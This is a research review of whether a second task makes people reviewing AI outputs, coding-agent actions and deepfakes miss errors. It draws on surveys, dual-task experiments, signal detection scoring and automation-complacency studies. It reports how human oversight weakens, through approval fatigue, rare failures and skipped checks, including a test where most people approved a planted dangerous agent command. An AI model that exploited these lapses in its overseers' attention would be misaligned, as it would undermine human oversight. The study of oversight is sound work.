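# Divided attention and the human review of AI outputs

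## What a reviewer of AI outputs does, and how a second task is tested

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks something an AI system has written, decided or proposed to do, then accepts, corrects or rejects it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and much of the case for using fallible AI in serious work assumes that somebody will catch the mistakes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) say in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that such rules take it for granted that oversight is feasible and leave open what it looks like in everyday work.

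Programmers often review AI outputs while doing other work. For example, a programmer may give a task to a coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands without step-by-step direction, and answer messages from colleagues while it runs. Every so often the agent stops and displays a command for the programmer to approve. When the finished changes arrive, spread over a dozen files, the programmer is in the middle of writing a reply, and skims the changes before accepting them.

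For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom use such tools several times a day. Eleven switched to another work task while an agent ran, and seven turned to their phones or to social media. Participants could not plan around the wait because a run might take "five seconds, or like an hour".

### Three review jobs

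The programmer in this example does several kinds of checking, and a second task need not harm them all equally.

Judging a finished output is the most familiar kind of review. The output doesn't change during the review, so the reviewer can reread it, run tests on it, or put it aside and come back. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked about this more than any other form of oversight. They typically go file by file through a diff, a display of the changed lines. This is hard work even with full attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% said they had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

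Approving actions differs from reviewing code because the reviewer has to predict the effects of something that has not happened yet. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, and the finished code may show no trace of either. Developers who are careful with code do not seem to be similarly careful with actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a gap small enough to be chance. Some of this is sensible, since many actions are harmless. But Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and a third said they had grown less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush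 to deliver something".

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so the figure may well be too low for people guarding a real project, but even if the true rate were three times as high, most people would still fail to refuse the command.

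The remaining job, monitoring, means watching a system that seldom fails and stepping in when it does. Nothing prompts the reviewer when a decision is due. Developers differ a good deal in how much they monitor. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent in real time, while 57% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched its output and intervened when needed. Task size may explain part of the difference, since the interviewees tended to hand over small tasks that finished quickly. People who do watch can still miss things. One daily user in the study by Pu and colleagues kept missing the moment when a run finished, despite looking out for it.

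In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic checker the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. The checker lets routine actions through and blocks risky ones, so the person answers far fewer prompts and mainly monitors the work and reviews the finished output. This also lets people do more at once. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed.

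Surveys can suggest that a second task causes reviewers to miss errors, but they can't establish it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who rated monitoring agents alongside other tasks as more demanding also agreed more often that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. The correlation is weak (about 0.24, where 1 would be perfect), and it could run in either direction or reflect a third factor, such as a heavy workload. To test whether the second task causes missed errors, researchers have to control when reviewers do it.

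### The dual-task experiment

In a dual-task experiment, people perform the primary task (here, review) alone, the secondary task alone, and both together. Experimenters usually vary the order so that practice does not distort the comparison. Dual-task interference is the loss of speed or accuracy when people do both tasks at once. Theorists disagree about why it occurs, but researchers can measure it without knowing the cause.

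Plummer and Eskes (2015), in *Measuring treatment effects on dual-task performance*, give the usual formula for the dual-task effect:

DTE (%) = (score with both tasks − score alone) ÷ score alone × 100

For measures where a higher number is worse, such as reaction time, the sign is flipped so that a negative result always means performance was worse with the second task and a positive result means it was better. In *Task Prioritization in Dual-Tasking*, participants scored 63.1% on a memory task alone and 49.6% when they did it alongside a driving task, which gives an effect of about −21%.

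A researcher who tests two tasks together needs to score both. Plummer and Eskes make this point about patients who walk while doing mental work, and it also applies to the programmer with the messages. Suppose that review gets worse when messages arrive. If the replies get worse too, the two tasks together probably demand more than the person can manage. If the replies are as good as ever, the person has kept them up by letting review slip. If the replies are better than when replying was the only task, the person gave them too much attention, and an instruction to put review first might fix the problem. A study that scored only review would get the same result in all three cases. It could also miss the interference entirely if review held up because the reviewer had stopped reading the messages.

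Effects given as percentages should be reported with the raw scores. A reviewer whose catch rate falls from 90% to 81% and one whose rate falls from 20% to 18% both show an effect of −10%, but the number of missed faults nearly doubles for the first (from 10% to 19% of all faults) and hardly changes for the second (from 80% to 82%).

Background music or a silent video is a secondary stimulus rather than a secondary task, because it requires no response. The experimenter can compare review with and without it, but has no second score to show how much attention it took.

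### Ways of imposing load

Messages vary too much to make a good laboratory task, so researchers substitute tasks that place demands on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. In an n-back task, the person sees or hears a series of items and says whether each one matches the item n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the series is K, T, K, the person should answer "yes" at the second K. The person has to update the remembered list with every new item. In a digit-holding task, which is simpler, the person memorises a string of digits, does the primary task, and then repeats the string. *Attention in our digital ecosystem* recounts that the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch combined digit span with a reasoning task in this way in their research on working memory.

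Researchers also use second tasks to measure the load a primary task imposes. *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) separates tasks that induce load from tasks that assess it. A second task that induces load has to compete with the primary task, while one that assesses load should be light enough not to interfere, so that slow responses on it show how demanding the primary task is. Studies that use a second task to assess load provide little evidence about whether distraction makes reviewers miss faults.

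Two studies "under load" may also not impose the same load. Esmaeili Bijarsari complains that most researchers build a second task to suit their own experiment and seldom explain the choice. Attempts to validate even the popular n-back task as a measure of working memory have had mixed results. Laboratory load may overstate the harm of an inbox, because an n-back series continues whether or not the person is ready, whereas somebody answering messages can usually finish reading a function first. It may also understate the harm, because a string of digits is less interesting than a message.

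Much of the vocabulary here comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller set out as a theory of learning in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). Sweller argued that experts differ from novices mainly in their schemas, which are organised patterns of knowledge about a subject. He also argued that solving a problem by working backwards from the goal uses so much mental capacity that little remains for forming schemas. The practical advice that followed was about teaching.

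Cognitive load theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material given what the person already knows, from extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented. The two add up. Germane load, the effort that goes into learning itself, was originally a third kind. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* instead treats it as the working memory devoted to intrinsic load. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?* cites recent studies that favour a model with only intrinsic and extraneous load.

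For a reviewer, a change that touches many interacting parts of a program has high intrinsic load, and a badly laid-out diff adds extraneous load. An incoming message changes neither kind of load, but it leaves the reviewer less working memory for the code. Experiments that give people harder items therefore test something other than divided attention, even when both kinds of study report an effect of "cognitive load". Difficulty and divided attention can still interact, because an easy item may leave enough working memory for a second task when a hard one does not.

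### Scoring a reviewer

The percentage of correct decisions can be a badly misleading score for a reviewer, though it is the obvious one to use. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 100 outputs, 10 of them faulty, first without distraction and then while doing a second task.

| | Undistracted | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged (of 10) | 7 | 5 |
| Sound outputs flagged (of 90) | 18 | 9 |
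| Correct decisions (of 100) | 79 | 86 |
| Hit rate, H | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Accuracy rose from 79% to 86% even though two more faults got through, because fewer sound outputs were wrongly flagged. Sound outputs are so common that a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would score 90%.

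Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, avoids this by starting from two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate F is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. From these come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, and it is zero for a reviewer who guesses. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging an item, so a higher value means more reluctance to flag. The formulas assume that the reviewer's suspicion follows one bell curve for faulty items and another of equal width for sound ones, which is rarely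 exactly true but usually close enough to be useful.

For the undistracted reviewer, d′ = 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37 before rounding. For the distracted one it is 0 + 1.28. That is a small drop. The criterion moved much further, from 0.16 to 0.64. Had sensitivity stayed at 1.37 and only the criterion moved, the reviewer would still have caught just 5.2 faults out of 10 on average, so nearly all of the loss comes from reluctance to flag. (With only 10 faults, a real difference between seven and five could easily be luck.)

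A reviewer who has become reluctant to flag faults can catch the missed ones by flagging more readily, though this also produces more false alarms. It helps much less if the reviewer can no longer tell good outputs from bad. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is a hit rate, and we can't tell which problem the testers had without also knowing how often they refused safe commands.

People watching for rare events can also detect fewer of them as time passes, which is called the vigilance decrement. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cite a monotonous task in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes. Researchers still dispute whether such work exhausts people or bores them. Refusals also fell among the testers at Anthropic, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but each tester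 saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people.

Results like these have four possible explanations. One is that divided attention reduces accuracy because the second task takes up working memory and time needed for review. Another is that busy people check automation less, and so miss faults they would have recognised had they looked. A more hopeful view is that a second stimulus can keep a reviewer alert when the work is dull, which a small 2026 experiment on voice deepfakes seemed to support. The sceptical view is that missed errors come mainly from other causes, such as a reviewer's lack of knowledge or an output that is too hard to check, so removing the second task would change little.

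## The case that divided attention makes reviewers miss more

People can do very little deliberate thinking at any one moment, and checking an AI output takes deliberate thinking. To judge a line of code, a reviewer has to recall what the function should do, work out what the line does, and notice that the two differ. Answering a message during the review takes some of the same capacity and leaves less for the code, so the reviewer should miss more faults, however conscientious or well trained they are.

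Brain recordings give some support to the idea that catching an AI's errors takes this kind of work. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) describes the brain's electrical responses to AI output that contained hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that are false. Recognising a hallucination involved attention, inference and retrieval from memory. The response to false words differed from the response to true ones only when the person recognised the falsehood, so people don't seem to detect fluent errors automatically. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI also found that reviewing and editing its notes took significant effort.

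Many reviewers surely take turns between tasks, finishing a message before they go back to the code, but they still give a running agent some of their attention. Pu and colleagues found that the agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so its user keeps checking on it while doing the other job. Reviewers also may not notice that they have stopped concentrating. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly".

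### Two accounts of the limit

In *Attention and Effort* (1973), Daniel Kahneman treated attention as a limited supply of mental effort that several activities can draw on at once. People divide it according to what they intend to do and what catches their attention, such as a sudden noise. Two easy tasks may both get the effort they need, but when their combined demand exceeds the supply, at least one gets too little. Beyond that point, a slightly harder second task should do slightly more harm. Kahneman also held that demanding work raises arousal, which increases the supply, so a second task may add a little capacity, though usually less than it uses.

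The trouble with this account is that nobody can measure the supply directly. If the only evidence that two tasks share a resource is that they interfere, then citing the shared resource doesn't explain the interference. (Multiple-resource theorists, who divide the supply into separate pools for different senses and kinds of response, face the same complaint.)

The psychologist Harold Pashler's bottleneck account is stricter and easier to test. It divides each task into perceiving a stimulus, choosing a response (the central stage), and carrying out that response. Stages of different tasks can overlap, but only one central stage can run at a time. Pashler also counts memory retrieval as central work, and the brain recordings suggest that catching a hallucination requires retrieval.

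Suppose that a tone sounds and a letter appears 50 milliseconds later, and that the person has to respond to both. The tone task needs 100 milliseconds for perception and 200 for its central stage. The letter task needs 100 for perception, 150 for its central stage and 100 for the response, so alone it takes 350. Together they run like this, in milliseconds from the tone:

| Stage | Tone task | Letter task |
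|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0–100 | 50–150 |
| Waiting | none | 150–300 |
| Central | 100–300 | 300–450 |
| Response | from 300 | 450–550 |

The response to the letter ends at 550, which is 500 milliseconds after the letter appeared. All of the extra 150 milliseconds is waiting.

The account predicts that the wait shrinks by a millisecond for every millisecond the letter is delayed, and disappears once the gap reaches 200 milliseconds. Blurring the letter so that perception takes 180 milliseconds instead of 100 should not change the total time, because the extra 80 falls within the wait. Making the decision about the letter take 80 milliseconds longer should add the full 80. Practice shortens the delay, but young adults still show it after days of training. The delay also appears outside simple laboratory tasks. Pashler and two colleagues found that people in a driving simulator braked later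 when they had just had to respond to a tone.

Shared capacity can produce the same 500 milliseconds. If the two central stages run side by side at half speed instead of queueing, then at 150 milliseconds each task has 150 milliseconds of central work left. Both finish at 450, and the response to the letter comes when it did before. But the tone task's central stage now ends at 450 instead of 300. Sharing therefore delays both tasks, whereas a strict bottleneck delays only the one that reaches the central stage second.

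The difference probably matters less to reviewers than to theorists. Reviewing a file involves a long series of small decisions, and a message can arrive between any two of them.

### How a delay becomes an error

A delay of 150 milliseconds does no harm if the code stays on the screen. The reviewer takes slightly longer and finds the same faults. The delay starts to reduce accuracy when the reviewer's time is limited.

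In an invented example, a reviewer has two seconds to look at a video clip and checks one feature at a time, such as the lips and then the eyes. Each check takes 350 milliseconds alone and 500 when the reviewer has to process an item from a second task first. The undistracted reviewer completes five checks and the distracted one four. If each check has a 20% chance of exposing a fake, the first reviewer has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of catching it and the second has a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, chance. The distracted reviewer's checks are as good as before, so the difference comes entirely from completing fewer of them.

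Monitoring an agent can work like this, because its log keeps scrolling whether or not anybody has read it. Finished code can be read at any pace, but a reviewer who has a deadline, or who habitually gives each change a minute, is still working under a time limit.

Divided attention can also cause errors by disrupting memory, even when the reviewer has no time limit. Some faults are visible only to a reviewer who has two facts in mind at once, for example that one file stores a price in cents and another treats it as dollars. The reviewer has to keep the first fact in working memory until they reach the second. If a message arrives in between, they may forget the first fact and see nothing wrong with the second file.

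Time pressure seems to hurt people's performance when they work with AI. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, researchers gave 485 people puzzles and an AI assistant, and limited half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit generally lowered accuracy, and people still relied heavily on the assistant. Finding out whether a second task uses up enough time or memory to matter requires an experiment that includes one.

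### Counting digits while judging videos

The best experiment of this kind concerns deepfakes, recordings faked or altered with machine learning. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, had people watch silent clips of faces online and say whether each was real or fake. In the baseline condition, half the clips were fake, participants could take as long as they liked, and they learned after each clip whether they had been right. In the divided-attention condition, nine digits also appeared on the video, one every 0.45 seconds. Participants counted the odd ones and reported the count after judging the clip.

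The paper reports 180 participants per condition, but its test statistics are consistent with about 90 in each group compared, probably because the other half of each condition saw fakes whose flaws a computer model had exaggerated. The results for ordinary fakes were as follows.

| Condition | Fakes caught | Real clips wrongly flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
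| Counting digits | 67.4% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Clips cut to two seconds | 65.3% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Only one clip in five fake | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |

Counting digits lowered sensitivity by nearly half a standard deviation (d = 0.46) and did not significantly change the criterion. Distracted viewers were about as willing as others to call a clip fake but worse at telling which clips were fake, as expected if attention has a limited capacity. Cutting the clips to two seconds lowered sensitivity by almost the same amount, which fits the idea that a second task impairs detection partly by using up viewing time.

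The effect is real but modest. People who were counting as a second task missed about six more of every 100 fakes, which lowered the hit rate by 8%. Making fakes rare lowered it about three times as much (25%), mainly by shifting the criterion, so that people became more reluctant to call anything fake. They could still tell fakes from real items nearly as well as before.

Reviewers of AI work may well face both distraction and rare errors, since most of what they check is sound. Josephs and colleagues suggest that the effects might stack, but they did not test the combination. A rough estimate is possible because the formulas for d′ and c can be rearranged to give z(H) = d′ ÷ 2 − c. If counting digits took the same 0.26 off sensitivity when fakes were rare, d′ would fall from 1.19 to 0.93, and with c still at 0.48 the hit rate would be about 49%. On these numbers, distraction would lower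 the hit rate by five or six points, on top of a much larger loss from rarity.

Some features of the experiment may have inflated the effect. The digits appeared on the video itself, so participants had to look at them as well as think about them, and part of the loss could come from looking away from the face. The counting task was hard enough that the researchers cut the session from 100 clips to 50, which gave those participants less feedback to learn from. No group counted digits without judging videos, so we can't tell how participants divided their effort between the two tasks, although the researchers did drop people who counted very badly.

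The argument from fixed viewing time can apply even outside the two-second condition, the only one that imposed a time limit. The researchers had excluded fakes with flaws that lasted for the whole clip, so the remaining flaws were visible only part of the time. Someone reading a digit while a jawline flickered could miss the flicker even with seconds of video left. A wrong line of code stays in place, and this seems to me the main reason to expect a smaller loss when people review finished text.

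Distraction only slightly reduced the accuracy of majority verdicts. The most common answer for each clip was right 84% of the time at baseline and 80% when people were counting digits. The paper prints an effect size of 0.01, but the two percentages give about 0.10, which is still small. Distracted people evidently missed different fakes, so their errors partly cancelled out. That helps a platform that can collect many judgements on one video, but it is of little use to a programmer reviewing alone.

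These fakes also come from a dataset released in 2019, and fakes have improved since. The researchers removed any that nobody could distinguish from the original. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking studies, found that detection gets harder as synthetic material becomes more realistic and shows fewer visible flaws. Nejc Plohl's lecture slides, *Psihologija globokih ponaredkov* ("The psychology of deepfakes"), report a recent study in which people recognised only 31% to 37% of the higher-quality fakes. Accuracy also varies widely between studies, from 58% to 89% for video according to *Is this real?*.

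If people can't spot a fake with their full attention, a second task can hardly make them worse at it. The six-point loss is therefore weak evidence about how distraction affects the detection of current deepfakes. It is better evidence about faults that a careful person usually catches, which include many errors in AI-written code and text.

### Later studies of load

Other experiments have not clearly replicated the result. Plohl, Mlakar and Kecelj (2025), in *Investigating the effects of an educational infographic and cognitive load*, assigned 229 people to high or low cognitive load and, separately, to see or not see an infographic about deepfakes. Everyone then judged 12 political videos, eight of them fake. Accuracy was 74.4% with the infographic and 63.8% without it, but cognitive load had no significant main effect.

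This null result is weak evidence against the capacity view. The check that the high-load group was under more load was inconclusive, so the two groups may have differed less than the researchers intended. With 12 videos, one lucky guess moves a person's score by about eight percentage points, so the study could have missed a loss as large as the one Josephs and colleagues found. The study also compared high load with low load and had no group without load. The 2026 voice-deepfake experiment likewise found no general loss under a light load.

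In *Under pressure*, a thesis from the University of Turku, 89 people judged under time pressure whether ten short videos were real or deepfakes. They were right on about 75% of the real videos but only about 48% of the deepfakes. Their ratings of their own workload did not predict their accuracy. The study had no untimed group, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the time pressure.

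*Too Distracted to Think Straight?* (Glinkowski, 2026), a study at Delft University of Technology, comes closer to AI review in its subject matter because it used true and false statements written by language models. However, its 159 participants were AI personas. Glinkowski, an undergraduate who could not get ethics approval for human participants in time, had GPT-5.5 play young adults with various traits. The personas' accuracy was 87% with no load, 84% with low load and 80% with high load, and the difference between high load and each of the other conditions was statistically significant.

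The result is weak evidence about people. A model playing a distracted student may make mistakes because it has learned that distracted students make mistakes. The personas' answers were also strangely uniform. All 53 in the high-load group gave the same rating for the load they felt. In trial runs with a smaller model, the personas scored 100% and the load made no difference. Even with human participants, the design would not have tested divided attention, because the extra tasks, such as writing a sentence in reverse word order, came before the judgement instead of during it.

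### A second task during AI review

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people miss more faults in language-model outputs, AI advice or agent actions when they have a second task to do during the review.

The nearest study is in *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Thirty people did two-digit sums while a computer-use agent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent fill three columns of 16 entries and put two errors in each column. Participants earned one point for every correct sum and three for every correct entry, and lost 12 for every wrong entry. The researchers set the penalty that high because people in pilot sessions overlooked errors when it was smaller, which suggests that they could choose, within limits, how much attention to give the agent.

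Each session lasted eight minutes. The researchers compared three ways of keeping participants informed about the agent: an ordinary chat window, a small text display at the edge of the screen, and the Sidekick system, which adds colours, thumbnails and a spoken replay of what the agent has done. The spreadsheet ended up with an average of 2.51 errors when participants used the chat window, 2.32 with the text display and 1.31 with Sidekick. Scores on the sums did not differ significantly.

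Participants did not achieve this by watching the agent more. With the chat window, they switched to the agent about 13 times a session and stayed nearly 13 seconds each time, or almost three minutes of an eight-minute session. With Sidekick, they switched about as often and stayed about nine seconds, although the difference in time was not significant. One participant found it "impossible to do the calculation and see the text at the same time". Another said that checking the agent "becomes an extra task".

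The capacity view can explain these results. If Sidekick made the agent's work easier to understand, reviewers would catch more errors with the same amount of attention. But Sidekick also used a second AI model to compare screenshots and flag problems, so some of the improvement may have come from the software's checking.

More importantly, every participant who oversaw the agent also had sums to do. In the condition without the agent, people did both jobs by hand. Nobody oversaw the agent with nothing else to do, so the experiment can't show how many of the 2.51 errors, if any, were due to divided attention.

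Other recent studies of people working with AI make the task harder instead of dividing attention. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had people identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst, and raised the load by obscuring the images and allowing seven or ten seconds. Cao's *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (2026), a trial registered in August, varies how hard the problems are.

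Some studies tested people only when they were undistracted. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people oversee a coding agent with no second task. These participants often missed defects that caused no visible failure, yet felt highly confident. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) expected to multitask while an agent worked, but did not do so in the sessions. There, the person and the agent together got one of nine attempts wrong when adding a pizza to a shopping cart, and ten of twelve wrong on another task. Error rates varied widely between these tasks, and where they are already that high, a second task could not measurably raise them. A researcher testing for that effect would need to choose faults that people can catch when undistracted.

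The missing experiment doesn't need to be large. If a second task lowered reviewers' performance by half a standard deviation, about as much as digit counting lowered the performance of people judging videos, an experiment with two groups of 64 reviewers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

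## The case that busy people check automation less

A reviewer who never looks at a fault will miss it, however much skill and working memory they have. People with other work to do may check a machine less often once it seems reliable, and spend the time on jobs that visibly need them. This does no harm until the machine fails while nobody is checking. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, who in 1981 called complacency "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Later researchers have focused more on behaviour. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of automation complacency involve someone monitoring an automated system less often than they should, and performance suffering as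 a result.

A reviewer's chance of catching a fault is the chance of looking at it multiplied by the chance of recognising it after looking. Lost capacity lowers the chance of recognition, and complacency lowers the chance of looking. For example, a reviewer who reads 90% of an agent's outputs and recognises 80% of the faults in them catches 72% of all faults. If a second task cuts recognition to 60%, the reviewer catches 54%. If the second task instead leaves recognition at 80% but cuts the share of outputs read to 67.5%, the reviewer also catches 54%.

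Signal detection measures do not separate the two cleanly either. A reviewer who skips an output flags nothing in it, so skipping lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20% starts approving a quarter of the outputs unread. The rates fall to 52.5% and 15%. Sensitivity (d′) drops from 1.37 to 1.10, and the criterion (c) rises from 0.16 to 0.49. The reviewer appears less perceptive and more reluctant to flag, but still judges the outputs they read as well as before.

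The deepfake experiment by Josephs and colleagues gave participants little chance to be complacent, because they had to give a verdict on every clip. Researchers studying complacency have to let people look away. They can then record where people look, or keep the workload constant and vary how much reason people have to check.

### Three tasks in a flight simulator

An early attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory mostly failed. Prinzel describes a 1989 study by Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, whose participants did a simulated air-traffic task for two hours, some with an automated aid that warned of collisions. The aid failed twice. People responded more slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues suspected that the session was too short and people had too little else to do.

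In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks and tested 40 people in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. They also kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching on and off pumps that sometimes failed. A computer handled the third task, monitoring four engine gauges whose pointers wobbled around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle. Usually the computer detected this fault, showed a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light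 stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key.

For some participants the computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%), and for others it always caught nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Each person did four 30-minute sessions.

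After the first 40 minutes, people whose automation alternated caught more than 80% of its failures, while people whose automation was constant caught only about a third. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every ten-minute block after that. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The people used to constant automation then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

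As a rough guide to these rates, if one glance were enough to spot a shifted pointer within the ten-second limit, somebody who checked the gauges every 12.5 seconds would catch 80% of the failures, and somebody who checked every 30 seconds would catch a third.

Lost capacity cannot easily explain the gap, because every group had the same three tasks. All of them had also detected most faults in practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. The people who caught more failures were no slower to respond, and they did not do significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. The others apparently could have caught more under exactly the same load. (A small cost may have escaped notice, though. In a companion experiment, fuel scores varied so much from person to person that a seemingly large benefit of automating other tasks was not statistically significant.)

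More surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference as long as it was constant. People whose computer missed seven of 16 faults were no better at catching its failures than people whose computer missed two. The researchers borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form an impression of a device when they first meet it and stop reconsidering it if the device keeps behaving the same way. Alternating reliability would keep them reconsidering it. This is plausible, but detection scores alone don't measure what people believed about the machine.

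In the second experiment, the remaining participants only had to monitor the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The gauges were evidently not too hard to read, and constant reliability alone did not stop people checking. The capacity view also predicts better detection when two tasks are removed, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations. The first experiment is stronger evidence for complacency, because the groups differed under the same load.

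Practice may also distinguish interference from complacency. In the companion experiment, automating the tracking task made people more accurate at monitoring the gauges by hand. That benefit faded as they practised, while the gap between constant and alternating automation grew over the sessions. With only six people in each group, this is no more than a hint that practice reduces interference but not complacency.

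### One failure in half an hour

Even the better automation in those experiments failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than a dependable machine would. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. One group did a simple watching task, another only monitored the engine gauges, and a third monitored the gauges while doing the tracking and fuel tasks.

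Most people who only had to watch the gauges caught the failure. Among those with all three tasks, about half caught an early failure and fewer caught a late one. People doing the simple task were also worse at detecting a failure in the last ten minutes than in the first.

People doing the simple task had no other job, so competition between tasks can't explain why they got worse. Their decline looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement, which may also account for part of the late drop among people with three tasks. It is less able to explain why people with three tasks were already missing so many failures in the first ten minutes. The competing tasks are the likelier cause of those early misses.

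Closing the inbox may therefore not be enough for somebody monitoring a coding agent. The gauges had four moving pointers to keep a person occupied, but an agent's log can be very dull, and a reviewer with nothing else to do may still lose focus.

### How load, reliability and trust shape attention

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of other available evidence. A programmer is complacent if they never open the test results after a coding agent reports that all the tests passed. They show automation bias if they open the results, see a failed test, and accept the agent's assurance that it doesn't matter.

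In their model, a person's attitudes and the machine's record together create a tendency to check less. The tendency is stronger when the machine has been reliable and consistent, and when the person trusts it. Whether the person acts on it depends on the situation, above all on whether other tasks compete for attention. When other tasks do compete, the person skips some checks. Usually the machine was right and nothing bad happens, which makes the person more likely to skip the next check. If the machine was wrong, the person misses a fault or follows bad advice. Noticing such a failure lowers the person's trust, at least until another run of good results restores it.

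Merritt and colleagues point out that other work can draw people away from monitoring a machine, even one they distrust. A programmer may think an agent is careless and still not read its changes on the afternoon of a deadline.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. This fits their model, because expertise helps a person recognise a fault they are looking at but doesn't make them look. Practice with a machine that mostly works only adds more stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Practice that includes failures may help somewhat, since Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards. Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about automation bias, concluding that neither training nor instructions prevent it and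 that it affects teams as well as individuals.

People's eye movements mostly fit the model. Merritt and colleagues cite studies in which operators who missed an automation failure had looked at the automated display less than those who caught it. But looking at the display is not always enough to catch a failure. Prinzel describes a 1997 replication in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing them. Participants with constant automation still did badly, and those with alternating automation still did well. So the difference lies in how much attention people give the machine, which depends only partly on where they look.

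That makes it harder to distinguish complacency from lost capacity. Someone who stares at a gauge while thinking about fuel isn't checking the gauge, but they may have no attention to spare, or they may be choosing to focus on the fuel. The alternating groups are the best evidence that people often do have a choice.

### When checking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers were calling people complacent merely because they missed failures. Someone watching several things has to look away from each one most of the time, so even a person with a perfect strategy will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would need to work out how often a person ought to check and then show that the person checked less often.

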